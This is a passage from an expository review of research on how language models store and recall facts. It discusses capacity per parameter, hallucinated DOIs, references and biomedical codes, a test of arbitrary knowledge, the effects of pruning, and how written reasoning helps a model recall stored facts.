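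This agrees with the theory, but the way of counting allows another explanation. The cut-off depends on both arbitrary and derived facts, including derived facts that weren't in the training data. With 16 rules, a model was trained on about 1,500 derived facts per rule, and with 6,400 rules, about four. If it learned some rules badly and gave a derived fact a very low probability, the cut-off would fall and more false statements would score above it, even if the model had stored the arbitrary facts just as well. A separate cut-off for the arbitrary facts would distinguish these explanations.

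In a related experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed the share of derived facts in the training data. Small and medium-sized models made the fewest errors on arbitrary facts when that share was moderate, while larger models were less sensitive to it. Adding more examples of a rule therefore doesn't necessarily help a model with facts the rule can't determine.

### From small models to large ones

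The largest model in these studies of capacity and learning had about 500 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. Some evidence suggests the results will carry over to larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter held across a 500-fold range of model sizes and for several model designs. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three stages in models with up to 400 million parameters and in one that didn't use attention. They also cite evidence that small models trained on invented biographies store and recall facts much as large language models do.

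In a more direct comparison, a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues added new facts to the training text of a large language model. Each time the model was trained on a fact, it assigned that fact a slightly higher probability, then gradually forgot it until the next exposure. Zucchet and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, although their model forgot faster, probably because its training data changed more abruptly.

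The numbers themselves are less reliable for large models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Lu and colleagues estimate that memorizing the 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data, or about 67 parameters per fact. That would be enough to store all the details of an invented person at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 appearances.

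Part of this gap comes from what the two studies count. Allen-Zhu and Li give credit for partly stored facts, while Lu and colleagues require at least 95% of the answers to be exactly right. Wikidata also contains many long names and identifiers, which need more bits than a birth city. But Lu and colleagues got their estimate by extending a straight line to a model about 3,000 times larger than any they trained, and Allen-Zhu and Li assumed for theirs that every fact appears 1,000 times. Many real facts appear once, among a great deal of text that contains no useful facts.

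Comparisons within one experiment should carry over to large models better than its absolute numbers. For instance, large models probably also recall a fact better if they were trained on it in varied wordings. The failures to derive facts are less certain to carry over, because they may depend on abilities that small models lack. Testing a model with 30 million parameters that has never learned arithmetic can't show how a large one handles the difference between two longitudes.

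Researchers can also teach invented facts to a large model after its main training, which takes much less computation than training one from scratch. Berglund and colleagues did this. But facts introduced in a short burst at the end of training may be stored differently from those present throughout, and Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest that learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. To check for such damage, a researcher can test the model on real facts before and after teaching it the invented ones.

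## Identifiers and citations with correct form and wrong content

Real databases are full of arbitrary facts that researchers can study without having to invent their own. Institutions assign numbers to genes, diseases and medical procedures, and publishers assign them to books and articles. Such an identifier usually combines a format that a model can learn from a few examples with digits that it has to store separately for each item. References to papers similarly combine a predictable format with details specific to each paper. A model that has learned only the pattern will give wrong answers that look right, such as a telephone number for the café in Lyon that has the correct dialling code but the wrong digits after it.

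### A DOI and a reference, field by field

A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication. For example, 10.3389/fdgth.2026.1783907 identifies *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026), a study of how models learn biomedical codes.

| Part | What it stands for | What a model could infer it from |
|---|---|---|
| 10. | The start of every DOI | Any other DOI |
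| 3389 | The publisher, Frontiers | Any other Frontiers article |
| fdgth | The journal, *Frontiers in Digital Health* | Other articles in the journal |
| 2026 | The year | The publication date |
| 1783907 | This article | Nothing |

A model that knows the journal and the year can produce 19 of the DOI's 26 characters without having seen the article. The last seven digits contain up to 23.3 bits, almost three times as many as a birthday. If the publisher numbers its manuscripts in order, the date narrows the range, but 200,000 remaining candidates would still leave 17.6 bits. Unlike an ISBN, a DOI has no check digit, so an error can't be detected from the number alone.

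Following a pattern can also produce a wrong identifier. The DOI of *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) ends in AIdbp2300040. The letters match the journal, *NEJM AI*, and its section for datasets, benchmarks and protocols. The "23" seems to be the year the journal received the paper, so a model that used the publication year would incorrectly write "24".

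References have more fields, and some of them depend on others. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for references on computer-science topics. One answer was a garbled version of a famous paper about models that look up documents before answering:

| Field | Real reference | GPT-4.1's version | What a model could infer it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks | The same | A few words from the topic |
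| First author | P. Lewis | The same | Very little |
| Last author | D. Kiela | S. Riedel | Partly from who usually works with Lewis |
| Year | 2020 | 2023 | Roughly from the topic |
| Published in | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* | *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* | The field, which leaves several candidates |
| Volume | 33 | 11 | The publication and the year |
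| Pages | 9459–9474 | 945–963 | Only a plausible length |

The volume can be derived in much the same way as a check digit. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* has one volume a year, so its volume number is the year minus 1987. GPT-4.1 got the publication, year and volume wrong, but volume 11 of the *Transactions* did appear in 2023. In another of Niimi's examples, the model moved a 2020 article in *Communications of the ACM* to 2023 and changed the volume from 63 to 66, which again fits the wrong year. Whether the model applied a rule or had stored which volumes belong to which years, each false reference is internally consistent.

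### Codes for symptoms, cell parts and medical bills

Biomedical databases use ontologies, which are standard lists of concepts with a code for each. The Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs and symptoms of disease, gives seizures the code HP:0001250 and ataxia, a loss of coordination, HP:0001251. You can't work out the digits from the names. Someone who knew all the codes in use, but not what they meant, would guess the code for a given concept correctly about once in 19,000 attempts.

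In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models for the code of every term in this ontology and in the cell component part of the Gene Ontology. They also checked which terms curators had ever used to describe a disease or a protein.

| | Human Phenotype Ontology | Gene Ontology, cell components |
|---|---|---|
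| Terms | 18,988 | 4,023 |
| GPT-4o right (%) | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B right (%) | 9.3 | 16.7 |
| Terms that curators had never used (%) | 40.4 | 54.4 |
| Right on those unused terms (%) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

These figures imply that the models got about 15% of the used symptom codes right and between 36% and 39% of the used cell codes. A familiar name was not enough for a model to get the code right. The average symptom term appears about 30,900 times in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, but its code appears only about once. A model's training text can therefore mention ataxia thousands of times without including its code, HP:0001251.

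The models also did better on symptom codes that begin with three zeros, even after Hier and colleagues adjusted for how often curators used each code. The researchers attribute this to the way models split numbers into tokens. Another possible reason is that low-numbered codes tend to be the oldest, so they have had longer to spread through the web.

Billing codes show the effect of frequency more clearly. Soroush and colleagues took the codes that a New York hospital system had used in a year and asked models to produce each one from its official description. They also drew samples of 200 codes per system in which common codes were more likely to appear. These are the results for GPT-4:

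| Code system | All codes: median uses in a year | Right (%) | Sample: median uses in a year | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM (older diagnosis codes) | 18 | 45.9 | 1,512 | 78.5 |
| ICD-10-CM (current diagnosis codes) | 9 | 33.9 | 1,735 | 75.5 |
| CPT (procedures) | 8 | 49.8 | 15,978 | 83.5 |

The hospital's records are only a proxy for the models' training text, and the models also did better on shorter codes and descriptions. Still, the choice of codes can change the score a great deal, which may explain why *AI integration in nephrology* reports 99% accuracy for ChatGPT 4.0 on diagnosis codes from a single specialty.

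Diagnosis codes are also less arbitrary than symptom codes, because each additional character makes the diagnosis more specific and the codes for related diseases begin the same way. When GPT-4 got an ICD-10-CM code wrong, it had at least three correct characters in a row 86% of the time. Errors were most likely after the third character. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives a typical example from the older system. GPT-4 gave the code for "nodular prostate" when asked for the code for "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction".

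Most wrong codes do exist, so a program that checks only whether a code is valid won't catch them. Among GPT-4's wrong answers in Soroush and colleagues' study, only 2.9% of the ICD-9-CM codes, 6.1% of the CPT codes and 18.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes were invented. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) found that 7.6% of GPT-4's wrong codes for the whole Gene Ontology didn't exist. The rest of those codes belonged to different concepts, often with similar names, such as two kinds of heart development.

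GPT-4 gave the right code for 12.7% of Gene Ontology concepts, 37.5% of ICD-10 diagnoses and 0.7% of Wikidata entries. Bombieri and colleagues sorted the Gene Ontology concepts into 50 groups by how many web pages contained both the name and the code. GPT-4's accuracy rose with frequency across the groups, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Averaging over groups hides the variation between individual concepts, so frequency predicts a single answer less well than it predicts a group's accuracy. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, and newer ones probably recall more codes.

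### Gene symbols and gene numbers

Human genes allow a more direct comparison because each has two official codes. The gene for tumor protein p53 has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. Someone who knows how geneticists abbreviate names could guess the symbol but not the number.

Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 600 pairs of terms and codes for each task. Each pair appeared 100 times, in five wordings. They then tested the model on those pairs and on 600 new ones:

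| Task | Trained pairs right, before → after (%) | New pairs right, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gene name → symbol | 79.5 → 98.8 | 83.5 → 87.4 |
| Symbol → gene name | 45.8 → 96.0 | 48.9 → 69.9 |
| Gene Ontology term → code | 1.0 → 43.6 | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Symptom term → code | 0.5 → 21.2 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Gene name → number | 0.0 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 0.5 |

Training on pairs of names and codes helped the model with new pairs when the code resembled the name, but hardly at all when the code was an arbitrary number. Pericharla and colleagues measure generalization by counting only the new pairs that the model got wrong before training and right afterward. By that measure, the model gained 1.2% on the Gene Ontology, but it also went from right to wrong on 1.3% of the new pairs, so it made no progress on them overall.

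The results for symbols are harder to interpret. A gene symbol appears about 9,300 times in PubMed Central on average, compared with once for a gene number, so the model may have stored many symbols before the experiment. The extra training could have taught it how to derive symbols from names, or just made it better at recalling the ones it had stored. Genes that received their names after the model's original training would give a cleaner test.

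Even after training on each gene number 100 times, the model reproduced only 1.2% of them. The symptom codes it learned had appeared in PubMed Central 2.5 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for those it failed to learn. Fine-tuning may therefore work best on facts that a model has already partly stored.

Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question, as in the reversal curse. Without extra training, GPT-4o gave the right code for 33.3% of the Gene Ontology terms but the right term for only 17.0% of the codes. Pericharla and colleagues suggest this is because articles usually put the term before its code.

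### How often models invent references

Estimates of how often models invent references vary widely. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates for ten models, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a range of 14% to 95% for the 13 models in *GhostCite* (2026). The estimates differ partly because researchers request references in different ways and disagree about how wrong a reference must be to count as invented.

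Some of these references end up in published papers or legal filings. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real.

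Of the 100 references that Niimi collected from GPT-4.1, 15 were completely right, 17 described papers that don't exist, and 68 described real papers with some details wrong. Searching for the title wouldn't reveal most of the errors in those 68.

The more often other papers had cited a work, the more accurately GPT-4.1 described it. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity of the generated reference to the real one was 0.75. Niimi fitted an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at about 90 citations and found near-perfect references for works with at least 1,248 citations. These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and 81 references, and Niimi read the upper one off the graph.

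Titles and first authors became more accurate from fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which collected about 12,000 references from each of several models, found that authors were the least accurate field. The two findings are compatible because recalling a first author is much easier than recalling the whole author list.

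The year was an exception because its accuracy was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 estimates the year from when a topic was popular. But the prompt may have pushed the model towards 2023, because it asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as its sample year. All four of the faulty references that Niimi prints in full for comparison are dated 2023. One would expect years to be fairly easy to learn, because many papers cite others by author and year in the running text.

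Web search reduces these errors without removing them. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a complete reference, with search switched on. The title and author therefore didn't test recall, but the other fields did, at least when the model failed to find the paper:

| Field | Highly cited papers (%) | Rarely cited papers (%) | Papers from 2025–2026 (%) |
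|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| DOI | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Pages | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |

Across all papers, the models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. With about eight fields per reference, independent errors would have left about 23% of the references fully correct. The errors therefore clustered in certain references, sometimes because a model had copied the details of another paper.

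Rao and Callison-Burch take the drop in accuracy from highly cited to recent papers as a sign that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Some of their evidence supports this. GPT-5 did not search for 49 papers, 48 of them highly cited, and still got 85.1% of the fields right. But recent papers are also harder to find online. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026. Its training ended before either year, so memory can't explain that difference, which Rao and Callison-Burch attribute to search engines not having indexed the newest papers.

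### What causes invented references

The lower bound based on singletons doesn't force models to invent titles, because training text usually mentions a paper more than once. Kalai and Vempala point out that this is true even of most uncited papers, and that the main exception would be papers published just before the training cutoff. They therefore suggest that limited capacity may cause models to invent titles, even though a model may have many more parameters than there are articles.

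The citation counts partly support them. GPT-4.1 garbled many papers with dozens or hundreds of citations. If models went wrong only on papers missing from their training text, it should do well on any paper with more than a few citations. The cause must therefore lie partly in how models store the text they were trained on.

A model may do best on highly cited papers because it has too little capacity to store the rest or because training didn't repeat the rest enough. Allen-Zhu and Li showed with invented biographies that a model can fail to store a fact for lack of repetition. To tell the two causes apart, researchers could repeat rarely cited references during training and check whether the model forgets other references as it learns these.

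Facts missing from the training text may still explain some errors in individual citation fields. Kalai and Vempala's argument is about titles, and a blog post or reading list can give a paper's title and author without its page numbers. The title of a paper with 50 citations may appear hundreds of times in the training text, and its page numbers far less often. Missing facts explain many more of the errors in ontology codes, since curators had never used about half of the codes that Hier and colleagues tested, and the models got almost none of those right.

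Models also mix up records they have partly stored. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 combined the right authors with a title that neither paper has, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi matched this to the 2020 paper, which has 19,612 citations, so rarity can't explain the error. Farné and colleagues report a reference to a non-existent paper by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, three researchers who have written together. The model could have learned that they write together without storing any particular paper.

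The prompt can also lead a model to invent references. Niimi's prompt required GPT-4.1 to list five papers on each topic, though it could leave individual fields empty. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the two GPT-5 models gave about 3,300 and 3,600 references, while every other model gave at least 5,400 for the same prompts. GPT-5-mini's low rate of invention may come partly from omitting papers for which it had low confidence.

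The evidence fits weak storage of titles better than their absence from the training text, but it can't show whether storage is weak because the model lacks capacity or because the titles aren't repeated enough. Page numbers and rarely used codes are different, because the training text may hardly ever state them.

### Questioning a model about its own reference

If a model has stored a paper, it should be able to answer further questions about it. Kalai and Vempala cite several groups, including Agrawal and colleagues (2023), whose work suggests that models have some information about when they are hallucinating and that extra questions can bring it out. For instance, a user could start several new conversations and ask in each one who wrote the paper. The answers should agree if the model has stored the authors, and will often differ if it has to make them up.

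Bombieri and colleagues' results for ontology codes support this idea. They repeated each question, changed its language and increased the randomness of the model's answers. The answers were most consistent for the codes that appeared most often on the web, and these answers were also the most accurate.

But a model can also be consistently wrong. GPT-4 gave only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 concepts in the Gene Ontology, so it must have reused many codes. In Soroush and colleagues' study, nearly all the models had the same most-repeated wrong procedure code, 84120, which is for a urine test. Asking a second model would not expose an error like that. Asking who wrote a real paper also can't reveal a wrong page number in a reference to it, so a user would have to ask about each field separately.

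Looking up a record is more reliable than having the model recall it. Kalai and Vempala note that a database could help even if it contained only facts from the model's training text. In *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the right code for 3 of 100 random Gene Ontology terms by itself and for 98 with a lookup tool. When Rao and Callison-Burch had models correct the references they had generated against records from publishers and libraries, the share of references without errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

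A model that can look up identifiers must still choose the right record. *Large language models as medical code selectors* gave 33 models search results from a list of primary-care codes. Most almost never invented a code, but they also rarely declined to choose one, and some picked a code even for a nonsensical description.

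## What larger models and longer reasoning do for each kind of fact

Besides letting models look facts up, developers can build larger models, improve how they train models of the same size, and have models write out their reasoning before answering. A model has to store each arbitrary fact separately, while one rule can cover many derivable facts. More parameters should therefore help mainly with arbitrary facts, and better training methods and longer reasoning mainly with derivable ones. The evidence on size and training methods largely fits this expectation. The evidence on reasoning fits it less well, because reasoning also helps models recall arbitrary facts they have stored.

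### A test made of arbitrary facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tried to measure only what models have stored. Of the test's 1,400 short questions, 557 come from Wikidata, and many of these are about the year an institution was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Li left out questions that models could answer by applying a rule, such as those about systematic names of chemical elements, arithmetic with years or alphabetical order. Li also left out AI researchers, partly because their field is easy to guess from where they publish.

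Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of difficulty. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. None of the six can answer the questions in tier 7. Each tier has 200 questions, and a model's score is its average accuracy over the tiers. Wrong answers and abstentions both count as zero.

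Li later removed 89 questions, nearly all because of ambiguous names, and compared 93 models whose parameters are public. The models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers correctly | Gain from ten times as many parameters (percentage points) |
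|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 (7.6 billion) | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 (235 billion) | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | 8 |
| 7 | None | 2 |

Model size makes little difference in tier 1, where even small models do well, or in tier 7, where even the largest do badly. The gains are steepest in the tiers between them, which fits the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues found for references. As models grow, the steep part of the curve moves to more obscure facts.

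Some of the 93 models use only part of their parameters for each token. Among these, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the number used per token explained 41%. This suggests that a model stores facts across all its parameters, not just those it uses for a particular token.

Larger models usually train on more text too, so the fit doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the extra parameters. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) describes a way to separate the effects of model size and training text. Researchers fix the total computation and find the balance of the two that works best for one skill. The paper calls a skill capacity-hungry if it does best with a larger model and less text than the usual balance, and data-hungry if it does best with a smaller model and more text. Arbitrary facts would presumably be capacity-hungry because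 each one takes up memory, although the training text must also be large enough to include the rare ones more than once.

### Newer models of the same size

On many standard tests, a new model can match an older one several times its size. An earlier paper estimated that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. Li asked whether the same is true of stored facts.

Doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.5 percentage points to its score on Li's test. If better training had the same effect as doubling the parameters every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would gain about 1.29 points a month. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

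Li also collected published scores on other tests and estimated how fast they rose among models of equal size:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at equal size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The more a test depended on reasoning, the faster its scores rose. Scores on SimpleQA followed a similar pattern to those on Li's own test, though the comparison covers only ten models. The academic tests mix stored facts with reasoning, so they are only a rough substitute for a test of derivable facts.

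Li concludes that better training can't compress arbitrary facts. A model can hold only a limited number of them, but a flat trend doesn't prove that models have reached that limit. Developers may have had little reason to devote training to the founding years of obscure museums. If they did, models of the same size might store more such facts.

### How far to trust the scores

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reanalysed the first version of the test, which subtracted marks for wrong answers. According to Li's paper, a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code set negative scores to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more often. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 questions (9.4%) to be ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers.

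These problems matter most when the fit is run in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Li had used this method to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the criticisms were fair and that the study had come out too early, and then dropped the penalty for wrong answers. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Such estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction, so they are too rough to establish how large a particular model is.

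The flat trend over time is more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC recalculated it with adjustments for developer and model family, without the landmark models, and with and without the scoring error, and it stayed close to zero every time. They also note that the comparison between total and active parameters is less decisive than it looks, because the active counts fall within a narrow range.

A model may decline to answer a question even when it knows the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. In tier 5, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. The newer model is unlikely to have stored so much less knowledge, but Li counts a refusal as ignorance.

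Some questions can also be partly guessed. A model gets half a mark for naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail, and 62 of the 345 researchers work on computer security, so always answering "computer security" would get about 9% of the marks on these questions. These questions make up half of tier 7, where the median score is about 8%, so guesses could account for much of that score. A founding year is much harder to guess, but models often guess anyway. They gave wrong years for 37% to 47% of such questions, compared with wrong answers to fewer than 1% of the questions about capitals.

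### What a model loses with its parameters

If arbitrary facts take up more of a model's parameters than rules do, removing parameters should damage recall first. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that making a model more than 30% smaller clearly reduced its recall of facts from training. A model made 60% to 70% smaller could still largely use information in the prompt, either to find answers in a long text or to learn a pattern from examples. The result was the same whether they deleted parameters or trained a smaller model from the start.

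A small model should therefore do better on a question about family relations if the question states the facts the answer depends on. But storing each parameter less precisely, in only 8 bits, did not stop Allen-Zhu and Li's models from holding about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of a model more selectively. They used the version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and proceeded in three steps:

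1. They split the parameters in some of the model's layers into components.
2. They estimated how much a small change to each component would worsen the model's predictions, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text.
3. They removed the components that mattered least on average from three of the model's 32 layers.

A component that the model needs for a single memorized passage makes almost no difference to the average, while one that it uses for many texts makes a large difference. The method can therefore find components involved in memorization without a list of memorized passages, although the researchers did use such passages to choose the layers. They then retested the model:

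| Task | Share of the original score that remained (%) |
|---|---|
| Reproducing memorized passages | 3–16 |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74–86 |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99 |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |

Much of this fits the distinction between storing and inferring. The model lost nearly all its memorized passages and some of its facts, but it could still answer questions from a text and follow rules, including those of a made-up language explained in the prompt. Facts survived much better than passages, which supports treating the two as different kinds of memory.

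Arithmetic is an exception, because it follows rules but the removal harmed it more than factual recall. In one school problem, the model wrote the same steps as before and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized many small sums or used a precise procedure that few other tasks need. Either way, such removal may affect an ISBN's check digit more than a family relation, although both are fully derivable.

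The damage to facts was also uneven. Accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on a country's largest city barely changed. Facts about who runs a company are more arbitrary, but they also appear less often in training text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether accuracy on largest cities barely changed because they are easier to guess or because the model had seen them more often.

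### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Written reasoning might help a model recall an arbitrary fact that it has stored but would otherwise fail to produce when asked, even though reasoning adds no facts to the model's parameters.

Calderon and colleagues tested for this by asking about each of their 2,150 Wikipedia facts in several ways. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To find out whether a model had *encoded* the fact, meaning stored it in its parameters, they used two tasks:

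- The model reads the Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name and continues it.
- The model reads the same text, but a question about the bassist replaces the last sentence.

If the model gives the right name in more than half of its answers to either task, without written reasoning, the fact counts as encoded. To count as known, it has to pass a harder test with no supporting text. The model must usually be right on all four of the remaining questions, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band. Comparing the results with and without reasoning gives five groups:

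| Group | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts, and reasoning reduced this to 11% to 12%. Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures became more common. Larger models stored more facts but were not much better at recalling them.

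The high failure rate partly reflects the strict standard, which counts a fact as encoded after one successful task but as unknown after a single failed question. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Someone who needed the facts only in the original direction would find fewer failures.

These results are consistent with the low scores in Li's hardest tiers. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia because it is a standard part of training text, so the models had probably been trained on them. Li's questions include much more obscure facts. Li also asked each question without supporting text, so the models may have stored some of the facts they got wrong.

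### Whether the stored fact was really stored

The encoding tasks are meant to detect whether a model has stored a fact, but it could also pass them by inferring the answer. Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning off for these tasks to make inference harder. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro select only answers that the preceding text didn't make easy to guess.

Neither precaution rules out guessing. A model could immediately infer "Norwegian" from the name Halvorsen without writing out any reasoning. The text about Love and Money gives the band's city and decade, which are clues to many facts but hardly help in guessing a bassist's name. A correct completion is therefore strong evidence of storage for names like Paterson's, but weaker evidence for places. Gemini's selection is also only a judgement about what is easy to guess. Running the same tasks on facts from after a model's training would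 measure how often it guesses correctly.

Calderon and colleagues then considered three ways in which reasoning could help, using the question of where the band Oasis played its first show:

- Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that the right one, the Boardwalk club, comes up occasionally by chance.
- The model might infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
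- The model might have stored the answer, with reasoning helping to bring it out.

Models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned, so more varied answers can't be the main reason it helped them. The Gemma 3 models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to think step by step, became less consistent. Training may therefore be necessary for reasoning to help much with recall.

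To separate inference from recall, Calderon and colleagues looked at the facts that models didn't know without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered between 40% and 65% of these facts when the model had encoded them, but at most about 20% when it hadn't, as one would expect if reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts. They acknowledge that inference could produce a similar pattern, since a model that hasn't stored where Oasis first played may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They favor recall because each question asks for a single fact and requires no chain of steps. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out educated guesses like the one about the Boardwalk.

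Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for facts from the least viewed pages and by 11 for those from the most viewed. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2. Much of the reversal curse therefore seems to be a problem of recall. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could often recognize an answer they couldn't produce.

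### How reasoning brings out a stored fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no reasoning. They used models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, they found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex questions than with simple ones. But there were few complex questions, so they could have missed a difference.

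Part of the benefit comes from computation alone. A model passes every token it writes through all its layers, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was just as long:

| Text before the answer | Right on SimpleQA Verified (%) | Right on EntityQuestions (%) |
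|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the setting. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the right year, with the long filler. The filler contains no clues, so the model can't have inferred the year from it.

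The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, and much more than filler of the same length did. For example, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal at first, but gave the right one after seeing a list of the first nine.

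The tenth king is a less clear case of recall than Pennington's year, because the model has to recall the list of kings and then infer the answer by counting along it. Listing the first nine may help the model recall the tenth, but it also turns a question about a number into the easier question of who came next.

Relying on recalled facts has a cost, because the model can make them up. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's reasoning with a web search:

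| Facts in the reasoning | Final answer right on SimpleQA Verified (%) | Final answer right on EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| At least one false | 26.4 | 32.2 |

Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the attempts containing false facts were still wrong more often. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

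Models may not yet reason in the way that best helps them recall the facts they have stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on closed-book questions with and without an added instruction to think step by step. Models don't need this instruction for mathematics, but the results showed that they didn't do their best reasoning on recall questions by default. Further training that rewarded right answers improved their reasoning on these questions.

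### What reasoning can't recover

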